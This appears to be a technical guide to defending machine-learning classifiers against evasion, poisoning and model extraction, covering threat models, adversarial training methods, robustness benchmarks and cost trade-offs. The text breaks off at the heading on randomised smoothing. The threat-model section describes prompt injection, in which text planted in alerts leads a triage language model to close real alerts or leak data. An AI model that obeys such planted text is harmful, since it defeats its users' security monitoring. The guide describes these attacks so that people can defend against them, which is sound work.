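# Defending machine-learning systems against evasion, poisoning and extraction, and judging vendors' AI security products

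## The three kinds of attack and what a defence has to achieve

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and how to resist them. Security products were among its first subjects. In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could alter messages to get past simple learned filters, and in 2006 others found a way to corrupt the data a program used to learn to recognise computer worms. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define the field's terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

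### How a malware scanner reaches a verdict

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A malware scanner is a classifier with two classes, malicious and harmless. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a fairly typical scanner for *EMBER2024* and released it with data on more than 3.2 million files, so anyone can see how it works.

The scanner first reduces a file to 2,568 numbers, which record details such as its size, how often each byte value occurs, whether certain strings of text appear, and details of its digital signature. It then runs the numbers through 500 small decision trees. Each tree applies a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the file exceeds a certain size or the certificate is older than a certain date, and raises or lowers a running total slightly. The scanner converts the total to a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the file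 if the score exceeds a threshold. A classifier with more than two classes works similarly, but it produces one score per class and picks the class with the highest score.

A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, chose those tests by searching for ones that separated malicious from harmless files in a large set of labelled examples. The labels came from other antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as harmless if none did on a second scan a month or more later.

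This process doesn't examine what a file does when it runs. The scanner relies on measurements that happened to accompany malware in one collection, which is enough for similar files. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless files raised an alarm, it caught 94.48% of the malware in a newer test set. It did far worse on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. On a summary measure of how well alarms pick out real malware, where 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722. The score fell partly because the second test had about 48 harmless files for each malicious one, but the malicious files were also clearly harder to detect.

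### Where each attack strikes

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input while the model is in use so that the model misjudges it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. To evade the scanner, an attacker changes parts of a malicious file that do not affect what it does, until the score drops below the threshold. The changes can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages whose operators sent 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

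In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the finished model misbehaves. The damage may be general. In one early demonstration, researchers put ordinary business words into training messages labelled as spam, and the resulting filter began to block legitimate mail. The damage may also be narrow, as with a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that changes the model's answer whenever a chosen trigger appears. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test.

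An attacker can often poison a scanner without breaking in to the vendor, because the vendor collects its training files from the public. Vassilev and colleagues list two incidents of this kind. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter, and someone uploaded many near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products, so that systems learning from it would misclassify that family. Both attacks came after release and relied on the models' continual updates. A product that retrains every week therefore remains exposed to poisoning while it is in use.

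Model extraction also happens after deployment, but it leaves the model intact. The attacker sends inputs, records the answers and uses them to build a surrogate model, a copy of the original or of its decision rule. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Many companies do this legitimately, but it is unauthorised when the provider forbids it.

Extraction is a security problem as well as an intellectual property problem, and the NIST guide calls it "a step toward other attacks". An attacker who owns a surrogate can examine it freely, find a change that fools it, and then try that change on the real product. This is called a transfer attack, and it works often enough to matter because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*,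 trained surrogates that agreed with antivirus products up to 99% of the time, using fewer than 4,000 queries. Malware prepared on the surrogates got past the products less often than malware prepared by querying the products directly, but direct querying was slow, and vendors could easily notice it when the product was online. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, report that surrogates of 11 real antivirus products matched the products' verdicts 97.43% of the time on average, and that changes guided by those surrogates evaded detection in 83.78% of cases.

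A product can unintentionally expose data that attackers can use to train a surrogate model. The email-security company Proofpoint used to write its spam model's scores into message headers, where researchers collected them and trained a copy. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw as low in severity, saying that the exposed score was an interim one, that its spam rules changed every five minutes, and that most customers also ran a second engine. These are the vendor's own assurances, and it still recommended stopping outsiders from receiving the headers in bounced mail.

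Attacks can also combine in other ways. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) collects examples, including poisoning that makes it easier to discover whose records a model was trained on. Some combinations work against the attacker. For example, planting a backdoor can make a later extraction less effective.

### Writing down the threat model

Whether these attacks endanger a product depends on who would attack it and with what means. A threat model records what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can reach or change, and what resources the attempt would take.

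Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, while in a black-box attack the attacker sees only the model's answers. Many real cases fall in between. For example, an attacker may know what kind of measurements a scanner takes but not how it weighs them. Testers use white-box attacks even where no outsider knows the parameters, because a defence that survives the worst case should survive milder ones.

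| | Scanner installed on customers' machines | Cloud classifier that answers queries | Language model that triages alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Run a malicious file unnoticed, or get a harmless file blocked | Get a malicious file or message accepted, or copy the model | Get a real alert closed or ranked low, or make the model leak data it can read |
| **Knowledge** | Potentially everything, since the attacker owns a copy and can take it apart | The answers, plus whatever the vendor has published | Rarely the model itself, though similar public models are available for practice |
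| **Access** | Unlimited scans, invisible to the vendor while the machine is offline | Queries through an account, which the provider can log, limit or refuse | Any text that ends up in an alert, such as a file name, an email subject or a log entry; usually no answer comes back |
| **Cost** | One licence and a skilled analyst's time | Fees per query and the risk of losing the account | Very little per attempt, though a failed one may leave evidence in front of an analyst |

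The installed scanner is the hardest of the three to defend, because anyone who can buy it can take it apart. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes how researchers did this to a scanner from the company Cylance. They found the list it used to avoid false alarms and exploited that list to get malicious files through.

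The triage model faces a different danger, called prompt injection. The model reads text, and a language model cannot reliably separate the text it should assess from the instructions it should follow. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text in the material the model reads, and the model wrongly follows it as an instruction. Like evasion, the attack alters an input at the time of use, but NIST puts it in a separate category, partly because the consequences go beyond a wrong label. For example, a model with access to mail or files can pass their contents to the attacker.

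The entry on the attacker's knowledge should not assume mathematical expertise. Much research has the attacker compute gradients, which show how to change the input slightly so that the score falls most. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection that real attackers don't do this. It suggests modelling them as people who try random changes and keep the best one. A defence that only hides gradients would not hinder such an attacker.

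### Measuring errors, with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly when nobody is attacking it, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. Suppose a scanner gets 950 of 1,000 test files right, but only 400 after a tester attacks each file. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 40%. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the scanner, and a better attack could lower it. Researchers therefore put most weight on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

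A stated attack needs a limit, or the attacker could simply swap the input for another one. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon): the largest change that a defence is meant to withstand. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the rule is

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where the bars stand for some agreed way of measuring distance. For a photograph, ε might cap how far the brightness of any pixel may move. Files fit the idea badly. A malware author does not care whether a change is small, only whether the program still runs, and some very large changes pass that test while some one-byte changes fail it. For a scanner, a list of the kinds of change it should withstand is more informative than a number. A vendor who quotes an ε for a file scanner should be able to explain what it counts.

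The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags. It looks like a minor figure and often decides whether anyone can use the product, because harmless items vastly outnumber malicious ones. Take a company whose scanner sees one million harmless files a day and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms a day.

A scanner that checks a million harmless files a day with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 1,000 false alarms. An analyst who spent five minutes on each would need more than ten working days to clear them. If 100 malicious files arrive on the same day and the scanner catches them all, only one alarm in eleven is real. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the setting at which the EMBER2024 scanner caught 94.48% of malware, there would be 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Joyce and colleagues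 note that many detection tasks need rates below 0.1%. A detection rate means little without its false-positive rate, and a defence that catches more altered files by flagging more of everything may leave its user worse off.

### What a defence costs each side

Since no known defence stops every attack, a defence's value depends on how much harder it makes an attack and what the user gives up for it. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) treats the attacker as someone running a business. The attacker has initial costs, such as gathering information, finding data and training a surrogate model, and running costs, such as computing time and fees per query. The attacker weighs these against the reward, which can be negative if the attempt fails. A defence can succeed without being unbreakable if it raises the total cost above the reward.

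A defence can fail this test even if it greatly increases the number of queries an attack needs. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) examined defences that monitor incoming queries for signs of an attack in progress. One of them raised the number of queries an attacker needed by about two-thirds, from about 900 to about 1,500. At the $1 to $1.50 that cloud providers typically charged per thousand queries, this added less than a dollar to the attacker's bill. In the most expensive case, where the service gave only a hard label (the chosen class, without scores), the defence added about $18. These figures are for attackers who had adapted their method to the defence, and a vendor has to assume it will face such attackers. Standard attacks against the same defences would have cost over $100 and usually failed.

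On the user's side, the main charge is accuracy. Adversarial training, for instance, which trains a model on attacked inputs, usually makes it somewhat worse on ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues work out when that is a fair price. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching to a robust model. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

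z = A × p.

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust replacement is worth having only if it loses no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means it must be at least 94.05% accurate. This calculation leaves out the extra cost of training. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should start with cheaper measures, such as restricting who may query the model, auditing a sample of its decisions and retraining it regularly.

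Raff and colleagues' own equations allow for a weaker conclusion about security products. If an attack that gets through costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the break-even accuracy falls from 94.05% to about 86.3%, and a ransomware infection can cost far more than ten false alarms. They single out products that run on customers' machines as a case for robust models. They also rate poisoning as unrealistic for the average company, but the Gmail and VirusTotal incidents show that it is more realistic for a company that trains on files and emails from strangers. The equation also counts accuracy as one figure, so it doesn't separate false alarms from missed attacks. If the 0.95 points of accuracy lost by the robust model were all false alarms, the company with a million harmless files a day would get roughly 9,500 more of them daily.

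### NIST's view of the known defences

Modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs of security under stated conditions. In the 2025 guide, Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that some theoretical results limit what common defences can achieve. Most defences are used because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them. When NIST released an earlier edition of the guide in January 2024, Vassilev said that anyone who claims to have solved the underlying theoretical problems is "selling snake oil".

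The guide ranks the options. It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification as having held up best against evasion, though each reduces accuracy, requires more computing or both. For targeted poisoning it lists mostly partial remedies, such as controlling access to training data and recording where the data came from. According to the guide, limits on queries can slow extraction, but a determined attacker with money can get around them. For prompt injection, it recommends that designers assume an attack is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text, and restrict what the model can do.

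## Training a model to withstand altered inputs

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it learns and training it on the altered inputs. Researchers have developed the method mostly on photographs, which suit a perturbation budget better than files do. They usually test it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, which give the brightness of three colours at each of 32 × 32 points.

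### The objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make a model's average error on its training examples small. Robust optimisation looks for parameters that make the average error small after an attacker has altered every example as harmfully as the rules allow:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective in this form and credits it to Aleksander Madry and colleagues. The objective is easiest to read from the inside out.

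The input is x, its correct label is y, and f_θ is the model with parameters θ. The attacker adds a change δ to the input. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

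Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. In the most common version, it contains every change that alters no single number in the input by more than the perturbation budget ε, which is called an ℓ∞ (L-infinity) limit. For CIFAR-10, the standard ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file, a change people barely notice. The inner "max" picks the most damaging change in Δ separately for each input and with full knowledge of θ, so the formula assumes a white-box attacker. E takes the average over the inputs the model will receive, approximated by the training set. The outer "min" searches for the parameters with the lowest average worst-case loss.

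### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the inner problem is simple enough to solve by hand. The classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin on an input x is y(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights and y is the correct label, +1 or −1. The margin is positive when the output is correct.

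An attacker who may move each number by up to ε does the most harm by moving every one of them the full distance, in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. Moving number i this way takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin. Adding these up gives

worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = 0 gives the input x = (1, 0.5, 1), whose true label is y = 1, a margin of 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so if an attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.5, the worst-case margin is 2.0 − 1.75 = 0.25 and the classifier is still right. At ε = 0.6, the worst-case margin is 2.0 − 2.1 = −0.1. The attacker produces it by changing the input to (0.4, 1.1, 0.4), and the classifier answers −1. The worst-case margin reaches zero at ε = 2.0/3.5, or about 0.57.

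The formula also shows why changes too small to notice can do so much damage. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures gives each of the 3,072 input numbers a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. The absolute weights add up to 30.72, so an attacker who can change each number by up to 8/255 can reduce the margin by 0.96.

Robust training of a linear classifier minimises the loss at the worst-case margin, which subtracts ε from the ordinary margin for every unit of weight. An input number increases this margin on a given example only if it points to the right class by more than ε, so training shrinks the weights on numbers that carry only weak evidence.

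### Searching for the worst change in a neural network

Neural networks have no such formula, so adversarial training looks for a bad change by trial. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (In this use it actually climbs, since the attacker wants a higher loss.) One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training inputs and add a random change to each, within the allowed region.
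2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input numbers, which shows whether raising or lowering each one would increase the loss.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, a number that started at 0.500 may go no higher than 0.531. If the step took it to 0.540, it goes back to 0.531. Numbers must also stay between 0 and 1.
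5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often ten times in all.
6. Compute the loss on the altered inputs and update the model's parameters to reduce it, as in ordinary training.

Each batch needs a new attack because the model has changed since the last one. On a linear classifier, a single step of size ε would find the most harmful alteration exactly. A neural network's loss surface curves, so a direction that is harmful at the start may stop being harmful partway, and several short steps usually find a more harmful alteration than one long step. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does the weight update that follows, so ten-step training takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

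RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score when someone finds a stronger attack. An ordinary model on its CIFAR-10 list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The model that Madry and colleagues trained with PGD in 2018 has a lower clean accuracy, 87.14%, but a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

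Training for longer can make a model less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new inputs peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates) and then falls for the rest of training. A builder should therefore attack a held-out set of inputs at regular intervals and keep the version of the model that best withstands the attacks. Multi-step training with this precaution is the sensible default for anyone who has enough computing power and can describe the attacker's changes as a set that a gradient search can explore.

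### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

The basic objective trains only on attacked inputs, so the builder has no direct control over how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, provides one. It starts from the observation that a model can fail under attack in two ways. It may get the input wrong even without an attack, or it may get the input right but with the boundary between classes so close that an allowed change crosses it. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term:

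min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over δ in Δ of KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x + δ)) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's class probabilities change when the attacker alters the input, and it is zero if they stay the same. The trade-off weight β sets how much that change counts toward the total loss.

Suppose that, with two classes, model A gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.6 under attack, while model B gives it 0.8 and 0.7. Model A has the lower ordinary loss (0.11 against 0.22), but its predictions change more under attack (a divergence of 0.23 against 0.03). With β = 0.5, the totals are 0.22 for A and 0.24 for B, so training favours A. With β = 6, a common setting, they are 1.46 and 0.38, so training strongly favours B.

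On RobustBench, the original TRADES model has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08%. Its clean accuracy is about two points lower than that of the 2018 PGD model, which has the same network design, and its robust accuracy is about nine points higher. The TRADES objective may not account for all of that gain. A 2020 model from *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reached 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy using plain PGD training with early stopping, though on a somewhat larger network.

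TRADES suits a builder who has already decided how much accuracy to give up for robustness. The builder can train several models with different values of β and pick one from the resulting curve of accuracy against robustness. The second term of the TRADES loss needs no labels, which helps anyone with far more unlabelled than labelled data.

Robustness can also depend on how sharply a network's activation functions bend, these being the simple curves that each unit applies to its input. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied this sharpness, measured by the largest second derivative, in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. Under TRADES and two other methods, robust accuracy was best when that value lay between 4 and 10. They trained only one model per setting, so small differences between settings mean little.

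### Single-step training and its sudden failure

A builder who lacks the compute for ten attack steps can use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step instead. Training then needs about twice as much compute as ordinary training. This can work well. A 2020 single-step model on RobustBench has 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is within a point of the 2018 PGD model's, and it uses a smaller network.

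Single-step adversarial training can also fail abruptly, often within a single pass through the training data. Accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to almost zero, while accuracy against the single-step attack rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Anyone tracking only clean accuracy and accuracy against the training attack would mistake it for unusually good progress.

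Teymourian and colleagues examined a model that had failed in this way after training with steps of 8/255. When they attacked it in the same direction with other step sizes, its accuracy remained high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255. The model had learned to classify the points where the training attack landed, but it misclassified inputs in a region between those points and the original input. A multi-step attack finds this region because it searches the space in between.

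The same team found a warning sign in the gradients. Single-step training already computes one gradient at the starting point and can get another at the attacked point with almost no extra computation. The two agree while the loss surface is nearly linear. In one CIFAR-10 run, their agreement began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the two accuracies visibly separated. The team's method, SORA, uses this signal to set a maximum step size, then draws a different step for each number in the image, from zero up to that maximum. This variation makes it harder for the model to adapt to one particular distance.

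SORA's advantage depended heavily on the data. On ImageNet-100, a set of everyday photographs, it reached 18.56% robust accuracy, compared with 15.52% and 17.18% for two earlier remedies. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it reached 35.54%, while the same two remedies reached only 1.90% and 1.89%. The team searched for better settings for the earlier remedies but found none that worked on the medical images without hurting results elsewhere. A fast method's results on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a company's own data.

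Single-step training makes sense for prototypes and for products retrained so often that multi-step training would be too slow. After every training pass, the builder should run a multi-step attack on held-out data and return to an earlier version if accuracy collapses. This check can still overstate a model's robustness. On PathMNIST, SORA scored about 45.6% against ten-step PGD, ten points higher than against AutoAttack.

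### Training against several kinds of change

An ℓ∞ limit allows a tiny change to every number in the image. Other limits allow different things. An ℓ₂ limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes, and an ℓ₁ limit caps the sum of their absolute sizes, so under either of them an attacker can make a few large changes. Blurring, fog and compression fit none of these limits well. If the threat model includes several kinds of change, the builder can give each its own set Δₖ and importance wₖ, and minimise the weighted sum

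Σₖ wₖ · E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in Δₖ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, did this with 21 attacks: three with ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ limits, and 18 that alter images in more visible or natural ways, such as snow, blur and JPEG compression. To check whether the goals conflict, they first took a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ changes, trained it briefly on one attack after another and measured the effect on the rest. Training on numerically limited changes helped against most of the visual distortions, but training on most of the distortions weakened the model against numerically limited changes. Across all pairs, the losses outweighed the gains. Training on the attacks one after another therefore works poorly, because each round partly undoes the earlier ones.

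One alternative is to run all 21 attacks at every update and combine the results. The best version raised average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.51% to 52.07%, and took an average of 47,824 seconds across the study's three datasets. Wang and colleagues' method runs only one attack per update. It chooses the attack based on which ones have recently improved robustness the most, counting each attack's effect on robustness to the others. This method reached 51.79% on CIFAR-10 and averaged 2,408 seconds across the three datasets, about a twentieth of the time.

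Most of the time saved comes from running one attack at a time. Picking the attack at random with fixed probabilities reached 51.41% in about the same time, and the difference of 0.38 points is no larger than the usual variation between runs. A builder can start with random choice and switch to a more complex method only if it helps on their own data. Clean accuracy rose from 82.90% to about 85% under both methods, possibly because training also included some unaltered images.

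Multi-attack training is the right choice when an attacker can choose freely among several kinds of change, but average accuracy hides the attacks the model resists least, which such an attacker would look for. In the same study, adding more kinds of visual distortion slowly raised the overall average while accuracy against the numerically limited attacks fell slightly. A buyer should therefore ask for the robust accuracy under each attack separately.

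### Adding synthetic data

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a model can learn to resist attacks on those without resisting attacks on new ones. Most of the leading models therefore also train on synthetic images. A generator, usually trained on the same 50,000 images, produces millions of new labelled ones, and adversarial training then uses attacked versions of both the real and the synthetic images.

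RobustBench lists models of the same design trained with and without such images. A 2020 model trained without them has 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy. A 2023 model trained with 50 million of them has 93.25% and 70.69%. Training methods also improved in those three years, so the extra images don't account for the whole difference.

Further gains have required a lot of computation. The leading model, by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), gained three more points of robust accuracy by using 300 million synthetic images and a larger network. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) estimate that training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also cite Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that, with current methods, more computing is unlikely to close the gap with human vision.

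Synthetic data is worth trying when a model resists attacks much better on its training examples than on new ones. The generator must produce realistic, correctly labelled examples, because adversarial training will reinforce wrong labels as well as right ones.

### What robustness costs

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but leave out what an ordinary model would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that figure for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The models fall into four settings, including CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last two columns show how far the robust models' clean accuracy fell below that of ordinary models, on average.

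| Setting | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below an ordinary model of the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
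| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

A company that could deploy the best ordinary model instead gives up the larger amount. The smaller amount is closer to the effect of adversarial training itself, but it is rough because for 94 of the models Bunzel found no published result for the same design and used a related one. With exact matches only, the four gaps are 7.92, 4.04, 13.96 and 8.52 points. The CIFAR-100 gap changes most and is still the largest.

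The strongest CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy, so the strongest model makes about thirteen times as many errors on unaltered pictures. It is an earlier adversarially trained network with an added component, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals.

The 75.28% AutoAttack score overstates the model's robustness. By April 2026, RobustBench listed its best known robust accuracy as 73.10%, after an attack that accounted for the added component when computing gradients. That puts it second to the Bartoldson model it was built on, which has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The component apparently made the network harder for AutoAttack to attack without making it more robust, which is typical of gradient masking. On CIFAR-100, a MeanSparse model's robust accuracy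 likewise fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, and RobustBench ranks it below a plain adversarially trained model with 42.66%.

The top of the CIFAR-10 list has changed little since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks the Bartoldson model first. Its tests used a quarter of the test images and omitted one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its accuracy figures were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Differences of that size between papers are meaningful only if the tests were identical.

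Habibi and colleagues report a higher robust accuracy, outside the leaderboard, for a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators and which was trained without any attacked inputs. It has 86.81% clean accuracy, and 76.63% robust accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for models that use randomness. But changes prepared on a different, ordinary network cut its accuracy to 70.59%. An attacker with full knowledge of a model should do at least as well as one who works from a different model, so the 76.63% must overstate its robustness, and the team says stronger attacks may lower the figure further. The approach is interesting mainly because it avoids the extra computation of adversarial training. It is also delicate, because doubling the number of dimensions in which each oscillator moves raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%.

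These figures allow a more realistic version of the break-even rule from Raff and colleagues, which assumed that a robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. Let g be the clean accuracy given up and R the robust accuracy gained, and assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If all errors cost the same, the robust model pays once the share of inputs that are attacks exceeds

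p = g / (g + R).

Comparing the Bartoldson model with the best ordinary one gives a g of 5.82 points and an R of 73.71, so the threshold p is about 7.3%. Few products face that many attacks. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, R is multiplied by ten and the threshold falls to about 0.8%. The case for a robust model therefore depends mostly on how much harm a successful attack would do, which a buyer can estimate better than a vendor can.

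### Why robust models lose accuracy

Researchers disagree about why models trained to withstand altered inputs become less accurate on unaltered ones. The loss of accuracy may shrink with the next generation of products if the cause is too little training data, but it will not if the cause is the task itself.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to altered inputs lies in the task itself. An artificial example shows how this can happen. Suppose one measurement is always +1 or −1 and points to the right class 95% of the time. Each of a hundred weaker measurements averages +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging all hundred reduces the noise to 0.1, so an ordinary model will rely on that average, which points to the right class about 99.9% of the time.

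An attacker who can move every measurement by up to 0.6 can turn an average of +0.3 into −0.3, which makes a model that relies on the faint measurements wrong about 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot flip the strong measurement, so a robust model has to use that one alone and is limited to 95% accuracy. No amount of data would recover the lost five points, because the faint measurements are both useful and easy to fake. Robust training places the same penalty on the weights of a linear classifier.

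Others attribute much of the loss in practice to poor training or a badly chosen goal. Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that robustness and accuracy can be reconciled under a better definition of robustness, since the usual one requires the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the right answer changes. The results with synthetic data also support this view, because clean and robust accuracy could not have risen together if models had already been at the limit of what the task allows. These results show that the earlier models were well short of that limit, but not that a model at the limit would lose no accuracy by being robust. The large gap on CIFAR-100 suggests that some loss will remain, or at least that nobody yet has enough of the right data to remove it.

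Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examine how human and machine concepts differ. They sample the images that a network assigns to a class such as "cat" with more than 90% confidence, by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network is that confident. They then estimate the number of independent directions in which the samples vary. This number is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for real photographs of one class. The network's "cat" region therefore extends in nearly every direction through the space of possible images. Most images in the region would look like noise to people, and any picture of a dog lies close to it.

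The theory predicts that more robust networks have class regions with fewer dimensions, and this pattern appeared across 18 networks. The regions in the most robust networks had about 250 dimensions. For a few classes in those networks, the samples began to look like horses, dogs or deer.

This is a correlation, and part of it may come from the team's choice of a 90% confidence threshold. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even about test pictures they classify correctly, so that threshold excludes far more of their "cat" region than it does for an ordinary network. The theory explains why adversarial examples exist, but not why resisting them reduces accuracy. It might be extended to do so, since a narrower "cat" region could well exclude some unusual cats, but the experiments did not test that.

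For now, the argument that some loss of accuracy is inherent in robust training is the most rigorous, though it rests on simplified models. The evidence from synthetic data is the most useful to a builder, because it suggests trying more data before accepting a large loss as unavoidable.

### Changes outside the training set of attacks

The objective contains no term for changes outside Δ, and high robust accuracy is little evidence that a model withstands them. Wang and colleagues started from a CIFAR-10 model trained only against ℓ∞ changes. Its average accuracy under ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ attacks was 31.13%, and it rose to 52.91% after ten passes of training on a mixture that included all three. Accuracy against the visual distortions rose from 35.88% to 50.67%, although the first figure partly reflects the test's design, because the team had adjusted the strength of most distortions so that the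 original model scored between 20% and 60%.

Some changes that people would consider trivial fall far outside the usual limits. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel leaves its content intact but changes pixel values at sharp edges by much more than 8/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 also excludes nearly all edits like the cropping and blurring that fooled the commercial phishing detector. A builder should therefore define Δ to include the changes that real attackers make before choosing a training method, because a better search for the worst change within Δ will not help against an edit that Δ leaves out.

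## Proving that small changes cannot alter a decision

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a given decision. A valid certificate therefore also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has thought of yet. The robust accuracy figures for adversarially trained models are weaker evidence, because a better attack can lower them, as happened to the MeanSparse model on RobustBench.

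A linear classifier's worst-case margin is already a certificate. For the classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5), it proves that the answer on the example input cannot change while ε is below 0.57.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which the proof reaches a stated distance, or radius. Most methods are cautious and sometimes fail to certify an input that no attack could change. A model's true robust accuracy therefore lies somewhere between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best known attack. (Similar proofs against poisoning limit how many training examples the attacker may alter.)

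### Randomised smoothing

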